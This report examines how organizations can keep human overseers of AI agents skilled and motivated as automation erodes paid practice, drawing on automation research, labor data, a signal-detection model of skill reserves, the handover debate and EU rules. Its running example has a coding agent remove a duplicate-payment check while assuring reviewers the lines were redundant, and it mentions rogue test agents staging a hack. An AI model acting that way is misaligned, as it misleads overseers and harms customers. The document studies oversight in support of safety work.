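# Keeping human overseers of AI motivated and competent when their labor is no longer needed

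## Why oversight has depended on paid work

Laws and company policies rely heavily on human oversight of AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee the systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, an agreed criterion or the law requires it. Oversight is deliberate in that somebody has to assign the role, train the person and make a place for the role in an organization. Making people capable of the work in the first place has been much less deliberate, and has happened mostly because they had a job.

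At a hypothetical company that moves money between shoppers, shops and banks, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks with software tools) maintains the code. It reads fault reports, writes changes, runs the tests and releases several hundred changes a week. Six people oversee it. They read some of the changes before release and watch the payment records, and they can block a change, undo it, or switch the agent off and maintain the service themselves. One week the agent speeds up a slow step by removing a check that stops the same payment from going through twice. Every test passes because none covers that case. Customers could now be charged twice unless one of the six overseers notices the missing check.

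Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. For an AI agent that changes a company's payments software, real-time oversight means blocking a single change. Systemic oversight means reviewing a month of changes and having the agent retrained or restricted, and compliance oversight means having an officer enforce the rules that bind the company. All three require people who can recognize a fault in the software.

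### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The problem with this arrangement predates AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described it in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider the human operator unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes a person worse at both.

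Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again, yet they will need more skill than usual because something has probably broken. They also need knowledge of the plant, which people retrieve reliably only if they use it often. People acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing what follows, so classroom teaching without practice does little. Operators must also keep the current state of the process in mind. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but a monitor who has to act at once doesn't have time to do this.

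Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a computer makes the decisions. If it decides faster than a person, and on more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the person should overrule it.

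Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training their operators.

Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument supported by a handful of studies, and some of its best-known points are conjecture. She reported only "some concern" that the monitors of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, relied on skills that later generations would not have. Still, her diagnosis has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found the same ironies three decades later, along with new ones in cloud computing. Direct measurements of skill loss came even later and are uneven.

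### Not looking, deferring, and no longer being able

An overseer can miss the double charge in several ways. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants, because it usually works. A complacent overseer approves the change without opening it. *Automation bias* means following an automated system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An overseer with this bias opens the change but believes the agent's note that the deleted lines were redundant. *Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. A deskilled overseer can read every line carefully and skeptically and still not see what the deleted lines were for.

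Complacency, automation bias and deskilling look identical from outside, because in each case the change goes live with a human approval attached. A small trial would tell them apart. Asking the overseer to spend an hour on this one change should remove complacency, and hiding the agent's note would leave no wrong advice to follow. Neither step would help an overseer who has lost the skill to review the change, so deskilling is a separate problem. Complacency and bias overlap, since a person who misses a fault because no alarm sounded fits both descriptions.

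Confusingly, "deskilling" can also describe jobs instead of people. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has used the word this way. In its example, AI would take over the complex planning in a travel agent's work and leave only routine ticket purchasing. The job would then demand less skill, although the agent might not have lost any yet.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

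*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) identifies four things an overseer must have to reduce risk, and argues that a person oversees effectively if and only if they have all four.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. The payments team needs a block button that works and a company that does not route changes around it. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button, or a warning that everyone ignores by default, a pseudo-option. *Epistemic access* means knowing, at least well enough to act, what the agent is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* means being able to decide on an action and follow through, which a person cannot do when badly short of sleep or when the work is so dull that any normal mind would wander. To have *fitting intentions*, the overseer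 must want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests suitable weight. Someone who cannot be bothered fails this condition, as does someone whose bonus depends on how many changes go out.

Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An overseer is then effective if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If a company appoints the six for show, and they cannot understand the code or cannot stop a release, they are not a safeguard and are not properly to blame for the double charges.

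Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of four conditions. They reason that being competent means knowing what to do and being able to do it, so a competent overseer is one who is likely to meet the conditions. That seems right as a definition, but the conditions describe an overseer at a single moment and don't specify how much knowledge is enough. An engineer who met all four when the agent was introduced may fail on epistemic access four years later, even if their title, authority and good will haven't changed.

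The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* discusses such a decline. It argues that overseers stay competent through practice, which the AI is now getting instead, so a better AI can mean weaker oversight. The article supports this mainly with reasoning and with benchmark scores showing how fast AI has overtaken experts. Those scores establish that the practice is moving to the AI, but they don't measure how quickly the overseers decline.

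### What the labor market supplied without a plan

Payments companies hired engineers to write software. Those paid jobs also gave the engineers several things an overseer needs, though the companies didn't intend this.

Paid work has given overseers daily practice. An engineer who changes payment code all day learns where payments can go wrong, and finds out within days when a guess was wrong. Bainbridge thought this combination of use and feedback indispensable, and the job provided it without anyone having to schedule it. Paid work has also given novices a way to become experts. A newcomer makes small, well-defined fixes, which a senior colleague reviews, and some years later the newcomer is reviewing other people's. The company is paying for the fixes anyway, so the training costs it almost nothing extra.

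Pay and career prospects gave people a reason to take care. Of the benefits the market provided, this is the most mixed, because an employer can easily reward the wrong thing. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that favor accepting AI output quickly. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that an overseer who must file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may leave a bad output alone.

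The job market also let employers choose among candidates by comparing their work histories and calling their former managers. This choice matters because good oversight depends partly on temperament. Sterz and colleagues expect conscientious people to be better at maintaining self-control, an understanding of the situation and appropriate intentions, and employers can probably hire for conscientiousness more easily than they can teach it.

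Of the four conditions, only causal power owes little to any of this. An employer or a legislature can grant it with a rule.

Daily practice ends first, when the agent takes over the coding and before hiring or salaries change. Nobody notices for a while because the first overseers are former engineers who still have their skills. The path from novice to expert closes next, and this loss is visible in employment statistics because companies hire fewer beginners. The pool of experts shrinks years later, when the people who trained that way retire. Pay lasts longest and can be misleading. Bainbridge saw deskilled operators insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that their work no longer justified. This order is an inference from how each of the four works, and no study has tracked them all in one occupation. If it is right, a company can have well-paid, willing and carefully selected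 overseers while fewer of them each year could do the work they are checking.

### Three situations, and where late 2026 falls

How much of this supply survives depends on how far automation goes. In what this report calls *employed checking*, AI does most of the production and companies employ people to check it. In *checking as the last skilled work*, people still need wages, but overseeing AI is the only skilled occupation left. In *no need to earn*, everyone has enough to live on without a job. Evidence from one situation may not hold in another. For example, a finding about bonuses may mean little where nobody needs the money.

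| | Employed checking | Checking as the last skilled work | No need to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily practice | Shrinking, with old skills still in reserve | Only what the checking job itself provides | Only what people choose or someone organizes |
| Path from novice to expert | Narrowing at the entry | Has to run through checking | Has to be built from nothing |
| Pay and career | Working, sometimes for the wrong thing | Working | Weak |
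| Pool of candidates | Former practitioners | People who have never done the work | Whoever is willing, or whom the state calls up |

In late 2026, at least in the most automated firms, paid employees check the work of AI. The closest view comes from Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. Employees have turned to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what they are doing. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news account of the study, reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29% (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic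 and the changing nature of work*).

The 22% is only a rough measure of how much checking people do. Meta-work includes writing instructions for groups of agents and sorting their requests, which is more management than oversight, and the figure excludes code that people read outside a Claude session. The reading load is easier to interpret. Hochstein reports the study's estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours, at 250 words a minute, to read what their agents write in one week. Someone who read for forty hours would finish less than a tenth of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, so careful checking looks like a delay to a company that wants speed.

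The entry path is narrowing too. Junior people fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires at Anthropic, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the same study, says that the company tripled in size in a year, so the number of juniors may well have risen even as their share fell. More directly, it reports that about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in an April 2026 survey that they had reduced hiring because of AI. Managers now look for autonomy and judgment, and give less weight to technical expertise. Hochstein objects that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers.

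Anthropic is an extreme case because it builds the agents and has arranged its work around them, but the same pattern appears elsewhere in a milder form. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are all Anthropic's customers, and interviews cannot show how common the pattern is. Still, reduced hiring with few layoffs is roughly what one would expect if the path into jobs closes before existing workers lose their pay.

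None of these numbers measures how well people are checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how well people can oversee and interrupt the company's agents, which would come closer to measuring this.

### Whether checking will remain paid work

Economists disagree about which situation comes next. Some argue that three limits to automation could hold even when machines outperform people at everything. The first is comparative advantage. As long as machine capacity is scarce, it makes economic sense to use machines where their lead over people is largest and leave people the tasks where it is small. The second is preference. Audiences still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten them for decades. The third is moral. Many people believe that a human should make certain decisions,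 or answer for them, however well a machine would do.

Each limit has a weak point. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but the wage could be too low to live on. Tastes change, and a large enough gap in quality may change them. The moral limit is firm only for those who would accept much worse results to keep a human involved. This limit bears most directly on oversight, but it offers less than it seems to, because a public that insists on a human signature creates jobs for people who sign without ensuring that they can spot errors, such as a payment that will go through twice.

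Another argument is that keeping AI on task will remain a human job because people know what they want better than any machine does. As AI gets better at the measurable parts of a task, checking its work will mean judging whether the result is what the customer or company wanted. Having a second AI judge this does not settle the question, because that AI may have biases of its own. If this argument is right, checking could well become the last skilled work, and it could be well paid. But people who know what they want may still be unable to tell whether the AI's work provides it. Everyone at the payments company wants customers to pay once, but it takes an engineer to recognize that forty deleted lines of code will make them pay twice. Engineers need practice to develop that skill, and the argument includes no account of where they will get it.

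The need to earn could also disappear while useful work remains, for example if everyone received a share of what AI produces. Whether people will still need pay is therefore hard to forecast, because it depends on politics and ownership as much as on what machines can do. Someone setting up a body of overseers can be more certain about the decline of practice and the entry path, since both are already shrinking while people still work for a living.

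## Deciding what people must still be able to catch

Skilled overseers take years to train and need regular practice to keep their skills, so anyone setting up a group of them should first ask which checks need a skilled person and how skilled that person must be. Some checks may not need a person at all.

### The case for leaving people out

A person who checks an AI that outperforms them can do harm by overruling it when it is right. Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task give a sense of how much. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such studies. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved results where people outperformed the AI and worsened them where the AI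 outperformed people. If AI keeps improving, adding a person will make results worse on more tasks.

Most of the systems in that review predate generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read 420 papers on newer experiments, and found the same pattern. Human-AI combinations beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself.

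These averages are weaker evidence against oversight than they look. The experimenters could tell whether the person or the AI did better because they already had the right answers, which an organization using AI on new work often lacks. The pooled scores mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, but an overseer's main job is to catch rare, serious errors. Results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in controlled experiments. Their estimates don't cover how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

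People may do more good by checking only some cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with online fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged statements true or false, and an AI estimated the probability that each was true. The study first measured how often participants were right at each level of AI confidence. If the AI is 95% sure, following it gives the right answer 95 times in 100. Participants who saw such confident estimates were right less often because they gave the estimates too little weight. They mostly overrated their own information and did not particularly distrust the AI.

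Agarwal and colleagues used these measurements to work out the best division of labor, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the uncertain ones. They then tested five designs in a second round, and accuracy came within 1.6 percentage points of their predictions each time. Leaving every case to the AI was worse than dividing the cases. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, because an uncertain estimate carries little information. The estimate did help when people had to decide every case, and showing it as one of three levels worked about as well as giving the exact probability.

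At the payments company, this design would send the six overseers only the changes the AI was unsure about. They might never see the one that removed the check on duplicate payments, because the agent had confidently described that check as redundant. The design depends on calibration, meaning that when the AI is 95% sure, it is right about 95% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can correct a badly calibrated AI with a sample of cases whose answers are known. Fact-checkers can take such cases from a database, but at the payments company somebody has to find out whether a sample of confidently approved changes was sound, and keep doing so as the agent's work changes. This takes far less work than reading every change, but just as much skill.

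Other arguments for leaving people out depend on future improvements in AI checkers and in alignment, meaning AI systems that reliably pursue what people want. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first determined, to their own satisfaction, that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this. Anyone who tried would need enough skill to judge the evidence without taking the AI's word for it, so the argument requires very capable overseers at least until the handover. Current systems are not yet fully aligned. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions a hack in July by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents.

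### Detecting errors, deciding what is wanted, and stopping the system

People can be worse than AI at finding faults and still be needed for other parts of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. A person can take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A person can detect and override errors. Or the person and the AI can work together and outperform either alone, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy. The meta-analyses show that synergy is rare, but they do not rule out that people are useful when the AI has stopped working or is wrong in a way it cannot detect itself.

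Some of an overseer's decisions can't be checked against a correct answer. The payments company must decide how many honest customers it will inconvenience to stop one fraud, and whether a faster service is worth a slightly higher risk of errors. An AI can estimate the consequences of each choice, perhaps better than anyone, but its estimates don't settle whose interests should count for more. Gaube and colleagues count judgments about justice and fairness as part of oversight for a similar reason. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only experiments with a quantitative measure of performance, so their results provide little evidence about choices like these.

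Anyone can be given the authority to stop a system, but using it well takes technical skill. A person who cannot tell a good reason to stop from a bad one will either stop the system far too often or depend on advisers, and if all the advisers are AI systems, they may in effect make the decision. Deciding what is wanted and holding the power to stop therefore require fewer skilled people than detecting errors does, but the decision-makers still need some they can ask.

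### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should keep. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, refusing is irrational and perhaps unethical once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less when statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

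Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said society would want to turn life-critical and safety-critical cases over to AI. He also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman's colleague Dean Ball had already told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will take control. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball thinks people in the industry accept this because it seems inevitable, whether or not they like it. The published lecture, *The Silent Consensus*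 (Ball, 2026), presents these views as his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. Teslo objects to a handover because she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards, or at what point most of humanity would have consented.

Amodei responded the day Mills's report appeared. He called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes even if this reduces efficiency or security. He also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic, and Axios stood by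 its reporting.

Outside commentators disagree about whether Amodei supports a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer that support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record. He objects that no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover, and the only one he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

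For someone planning a body of overseers, the two sides are closer than the quotations suggest. Both companies sell AI that carries out whole tasks, and the leaders of both say people should keep authority over it, but neither side explains how people would know when to use that authority. The comparison with cars works because anyone can count crashes, but a flaw in AI research may stay hidden until much other work depends on it. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision where AI helps to build the next generation of AI, which is probably some of the hardest work to check. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, worries that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If so, they could keep every formal power to intervene without knowing when to use it.

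### From a named error to a required level of skill

How much skill overseers need depends on the error they must catch. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a way to calculate it. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their case resembles the payments company with an added automated checker, separate from the agent, that scans each change for faults. The overseers come to rely on this checker, and Gan and Gan ask what the overseers could still catch without it.

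The company first names an error narrow enough that someone can collect examples of it and score people on them, such as "a change that lets the same payment go through twice." "Bad code" would be too broad to test. If a job takes several distinct skills, the company sets a separate target for each.

The company then works out what evidence would remain if the checker failed, and treats that as the baseline. Its ordinary tests would still run, customers would still complain, and an engineer with no special knowledge of payments could still read the change. A second AI adds to this baseline only if it would not fail in the same way, as it might if it and the human reviewer both relied on the same incorrect reference material. If the checker fails because the agent has moved on to unfamiliar code, that code will be unfamiliar to the overseers too, and testing them on last year's changes would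 overstate their ability.

After that, the company sets a target for *unaided detection*, the share of this kind of error that people catch without their usual automated checker. It must also limit the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct items that an overseer flags as errors, because otherwise someone could achieve perfect detection by flagging everything.

A standard measure from psychology, *sensitivity* or d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two rates into one number for how well a person tells errors from correct work:

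d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors the person catches. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

The calculation assumes that each change gives an overseer some level of suspicion. Suspicion follows a bell curve around a low average for sound changes and a curve of the same width around a higher average for faulty ones. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d′. The overseer flags any change that raises suspicion above a threshold. For the overseer to flag only 5% of sound changes, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above their average. For the overseer to flag 90% of faulty changes, their average must be 1.282 standard deviations above the threshold. The overseer therefore needs a d′ of 1.645 +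 1.282, or about 2.93.

The last step converts d′ into the skill that training has to supply. Gan and Gan square d′, here 2.926, to get 8.56, because the squares of d′ from independent sources of evidence add up. In their example, people without task-specific training have a squared d′ of 0.25, enough to catch about one error in eight at a 5% false-alarm rate. Training and practice must supply the rest, 8.56 − 0.25 = 8.31, which Gan and Gan call capability. If the company tolerates false alarms on 20% of sound changes, the required capability falls to 4.26.

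| Share of errors people must catch unaided | Capability needed at 5% false alarms | Capability needed at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 9.8 |

Tolerating more false alarms halves the skill needed for 90% detection, but someone has to deal with them. If the agent releases 400 sound changes a week, a 5% false alarm rate produces 20 false alarms and a 20% rate produces 80. A company might accept 80 for one week while its checker is down, but find 80 every week for a year unbearable.

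The company can measure its overseers' skill by giving them a mixture of sound changes and *planted errors* (known errors put into an overseer's workload to test or reward detection). Testing them with and without the checker shows how much the overseers and the checker each contribute. One organization in the illustration catches 91.1% of errors with its checker and 50.0% without it, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its capability is 2.46, and it would need about 3.4 times that to catch 90% of errors without the checker. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can detect a gap that large. It would not detect the 0.37 of capability that this organization would lose in one period without practice, so measuring gradual decline takes more cases, longer intervals or results pooled across people.

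The arithmetic assumes the two bell curves have the same width, and that the person and the checker supply independent evidence. Test results can show that either assumption is wrong. If the person and the checker together do worse than calculated, for example, they may be relying on the same clues, or the person may be deferring to the checker.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

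A *skill reserve* is the unaided ability an organization keeps so that people can take over before new training takes effect. Gan and Gan find that buying a better checker can shrink this reserve, even in an organization that plans ahead and bears the full cost of every missed error.

Practice is expensive because people work more slowly by hand than the AI does. An organization pays for it as long as the errors it prevents would cost more. Skilled people regularly catch a good share of the errors the checker misses, but when it misses almost none, their skill adds little until the checker fails. The organization takes those failures into account, but they are so rare that the last hours of practice cost more than they save.

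Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. In each, the checker worked for a long time before it failed.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Capability | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
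| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker has stopped routine practice and keeps only a little cheap training. On the day its checker fails, its people catch 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that people without task-specific training would. The organization recovers most of the difference within ten periods because it starts rebuilding at once.

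All of these figures are model outputs. Gan and Gan chose illustrative values for the cost of practice, the rate at which skill fades (15% per period) and the frequency of failures, and a period could be a week or a year. They do prove the direction of the effect in a simpler two-period version of the model. The proof holds if the permitted false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, or if the working checker catches at least half of the errors using only the baseline evidence. It also assumes that skill is worth less when the checker is better. Some tools may instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, in which case the reserve need not shrink.

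There is real-world evidence of the outcome. For example, doctors detected less on their own after AI was introduced in colonoscopy. But nobody has isolated this cause. In the model, the organization also loses output when people practice. If nobody needs to earn a living, people may have plenty of time, and practicing on copies of old cases would not slow the AI down. Practice might then take so little time and output from other things that it could continue alongside an excellent checker, provided people still wanted to do it.

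### Holding enough until new training counts

If an organization waits until the checker fails to retrain its people, errors will continue to arrive during the retraining. Gan and Gan work through a case in which people lose 10% of their capability each period and new training first takes effect four periods after the failure. Existing skill then has to cover the decision due immediately and those in the next three periods.

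If the required capability is 1, an organization that holds exactly 1 when the checker fails meets the requirement that day but falls short at the next three decisions, as its capability drops to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, after three losses of 10%, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share q of capability survives each period and new training first counts after L periods, the organization must start with the requirement divided by qᴸ⁻¹.

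To catch 90% of errors at the fourth decision, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the payments company would need a capability of 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4, on the day its checker failed. Its overseers would have to catch about 96% of errors unaided that day. If they started at 90%, they would catch about 81% by the fourth decision.

The multiple grows quickly with the training time. At the same rate of loss, it reaches about 3.2 if training takes twelve periods. It is smaller if trainees are already due to qualify during the gap, if the checker comes back early, or if checking by hand during the failure maintains people's skills. When trained staff leave, a smaller share of capability survives. The organization needs less capability in advance if experienced people join, and companies can still hire experienced engineers from one another. If overseeing becomes the last skilled occupation, or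 nobody needs a job, there may be no one to hire, and L becomes the full time it takes to turn a beginner into a competent overseer. Relying on volunteers who can leave whenever they like might also lower the survival rate.

The size of this problem depends on how long the checker's failures last, not just on its average uptime. Two checkers can each be down a fifth of the time, one in scattered single periods and the other in long stretches. With scattered failures, the first unit of skill in Gan and Gan's illustration is worth 2.46 in their units, whether or not the checker is working today. With long failures, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. An organization that faces long failures therefore has the strongest reason to train people after the checker has failed, which is too late for the first decisions they must make without it.

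### A minimum standard or the lowest expected cost

Judged by its average results, the organization that let its reserve run down to 0.48 was following a sensible policy. Averaged over periods when the checker is working and when it is down, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organization with the weakest checker misses 15.0% and has higher costs. But while the checker is down, the first organization misses 41.3% of errors and the second misses 23.0%.

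An organization that minimizes expected cost multiplies each harm by its probability, so it gives little weight to an unlikely failure, however bad. A minimum standard, such as catching at least half of the errors whenever the checker is down, applies however rare the failure is. Unless the organization is required to meet such a standard, it can fall short even if it counts every harm in full.

In the illustration, this 50% minimum adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organizations would already keep enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period by 0.106, from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%. That is still below the 1.203 cost with the intermediate checker, so the company could buy the better checker, keep its people in practice and still have lower costs, but it may not do so unprompted. An organization with the intermediate checker that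 bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails.

Expected cost seems a reasonable guide for harms that an organization can reverse, such as a double charge that the payments company can refund. A minimum makes more sense where one missed error could do permanent damage, or where nobody can say how often the checker will fail. Gan and Gan consider it an advantage that a minimum doesn't require an estimate of how likely rare failures are, since an organization can seldom learn this from its own history.

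### When no human reserve is necessary

An organization can do without a reserve if it can wait for the checker to be repaired. If the checker fails on Monday, the payments company can stop releasing changes until Thursday, and customers can keep paying through the old code. Delay works when the current situation will stay safe enough until the repair is done. An organization can also suspend the whole service if an outage would do less harm than an undetected error. Neither option works for a hospital that has to treat a patient tonight, or for a payments company whose faulty change is already live.

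A second checker can also fill the gap. Catching 90% of errors at 5% false alarms takes a squared d′ of 8.56. If a backup checker supplied 6.25, as the intermediate checker in the illustration does, people would need a capability of 2.06 on top of the baseline. If it supplied 8.31, they would need none. This calculation holds only if the backup keeps working when the main checker fails and does not miss the same errors. Outside experts can also take the place of a reserve if they can arrive before the next important decision.

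All of these remedies depend on somebody noticing the failure. A checker that is no longer competent to judge changes keeps approving them, so nobody delays them or switches to the backup. Gan and Gan suggest scoring the checker regularly on new cases from current work, because a fall in its d′ would expose the problem. Those cases need reliable answers, and if people have to establish them, an organization still needs a few people who can check changes by hand, even if it never plans to rely on manual checking.

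### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

According to Gan and Gan's summary, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and covers overseers' awareness of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article specifies how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would be competent if an automated component were unavailable. Neither sets a detection rate. Rules for airline pilots and reactor operators do require a minimum amount of recent practice. A company could appoint engineers who are competent on the day they start, but Article 26 sets no schedule for testing them again.

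The two articles do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The standards are still being developed and could specify how often an organization should test its overseers,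 and on what.

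## Recruiting volunteers when nobody needs the income

If everyone had enough to live on, the payments company could still offer its overseers a salary, but the salary would no longer attract people who would rather be doing something else. The company would have to find people who want to check an AI's code enough to spend a year or more learning how. Volunteers crew lifeboats, put out fires and try criminal cases, and unpaid programmers wrote much of the software that runs the internet. But almost all of them live in societies where most adults earn a living, and many have jobs of their own.

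### Why people do demanding work unpaid

*Intrinsic motivation* means wanting to do a task for its own sake or from duty, not for pay or to avoid a penalty. Much of the research on it starts from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. The theory holds that people do well and stay willing when an activity satisfies three psychological needs. *Basic psychological need satisfaction profiles at work* defines autonomy as the need to act from choice, without outside pressure; competence as the need to master a task and feel effective at it; and relatedness as the need for close, supportive relationships and a sense of belonging.

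The theory uses "intrinsic" only for activities that people find satisfying in themselves. It treats duty as an outside goal that a person may or may not have made their own. A volunteer who has fully accepted the goal should persist about as well as one who enjoys the work.

Checking an AI agent's code satisfies these needs poorly. The agent largely determines what an overseer reads each day. An overseer who finds a real fault twice a year gets little evidence of being good at the job, and may do all of the work alone. The company can improve this by redesigning the work, but fewer people will probably enjoy checking code than writing it.

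The main criticism of the theory is that its three needs may not be separate. *Need satisfaction, motivational regulations and exercise* notes that people who report that one need is well satisfied tend to say the same of the others, especially for competence and autonomy, so the questionnaires may be measuring a single general factor. An organizer who surveyed bored overseers might find low scores on all three needs and learn little about what to fix. The organizer would learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as letting some overseers choose which part of the code to specialize in, and seeing who stays.

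Laboratory experiments support the theory's claim that rewards can weaken interest. Typically, people work on an interesting puzzle, some of them for a reward, and the experimenter then watches whether they continue once no reward is available. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) pooled 128 studies of rewards and interest. Rewards for taking part reduced how much people later chose to do the activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Positive feedback increased it by 0.33. These results may not apply to volunteers who serve for years, since people in the experiments typically spent only a few minutes on a puzzle.

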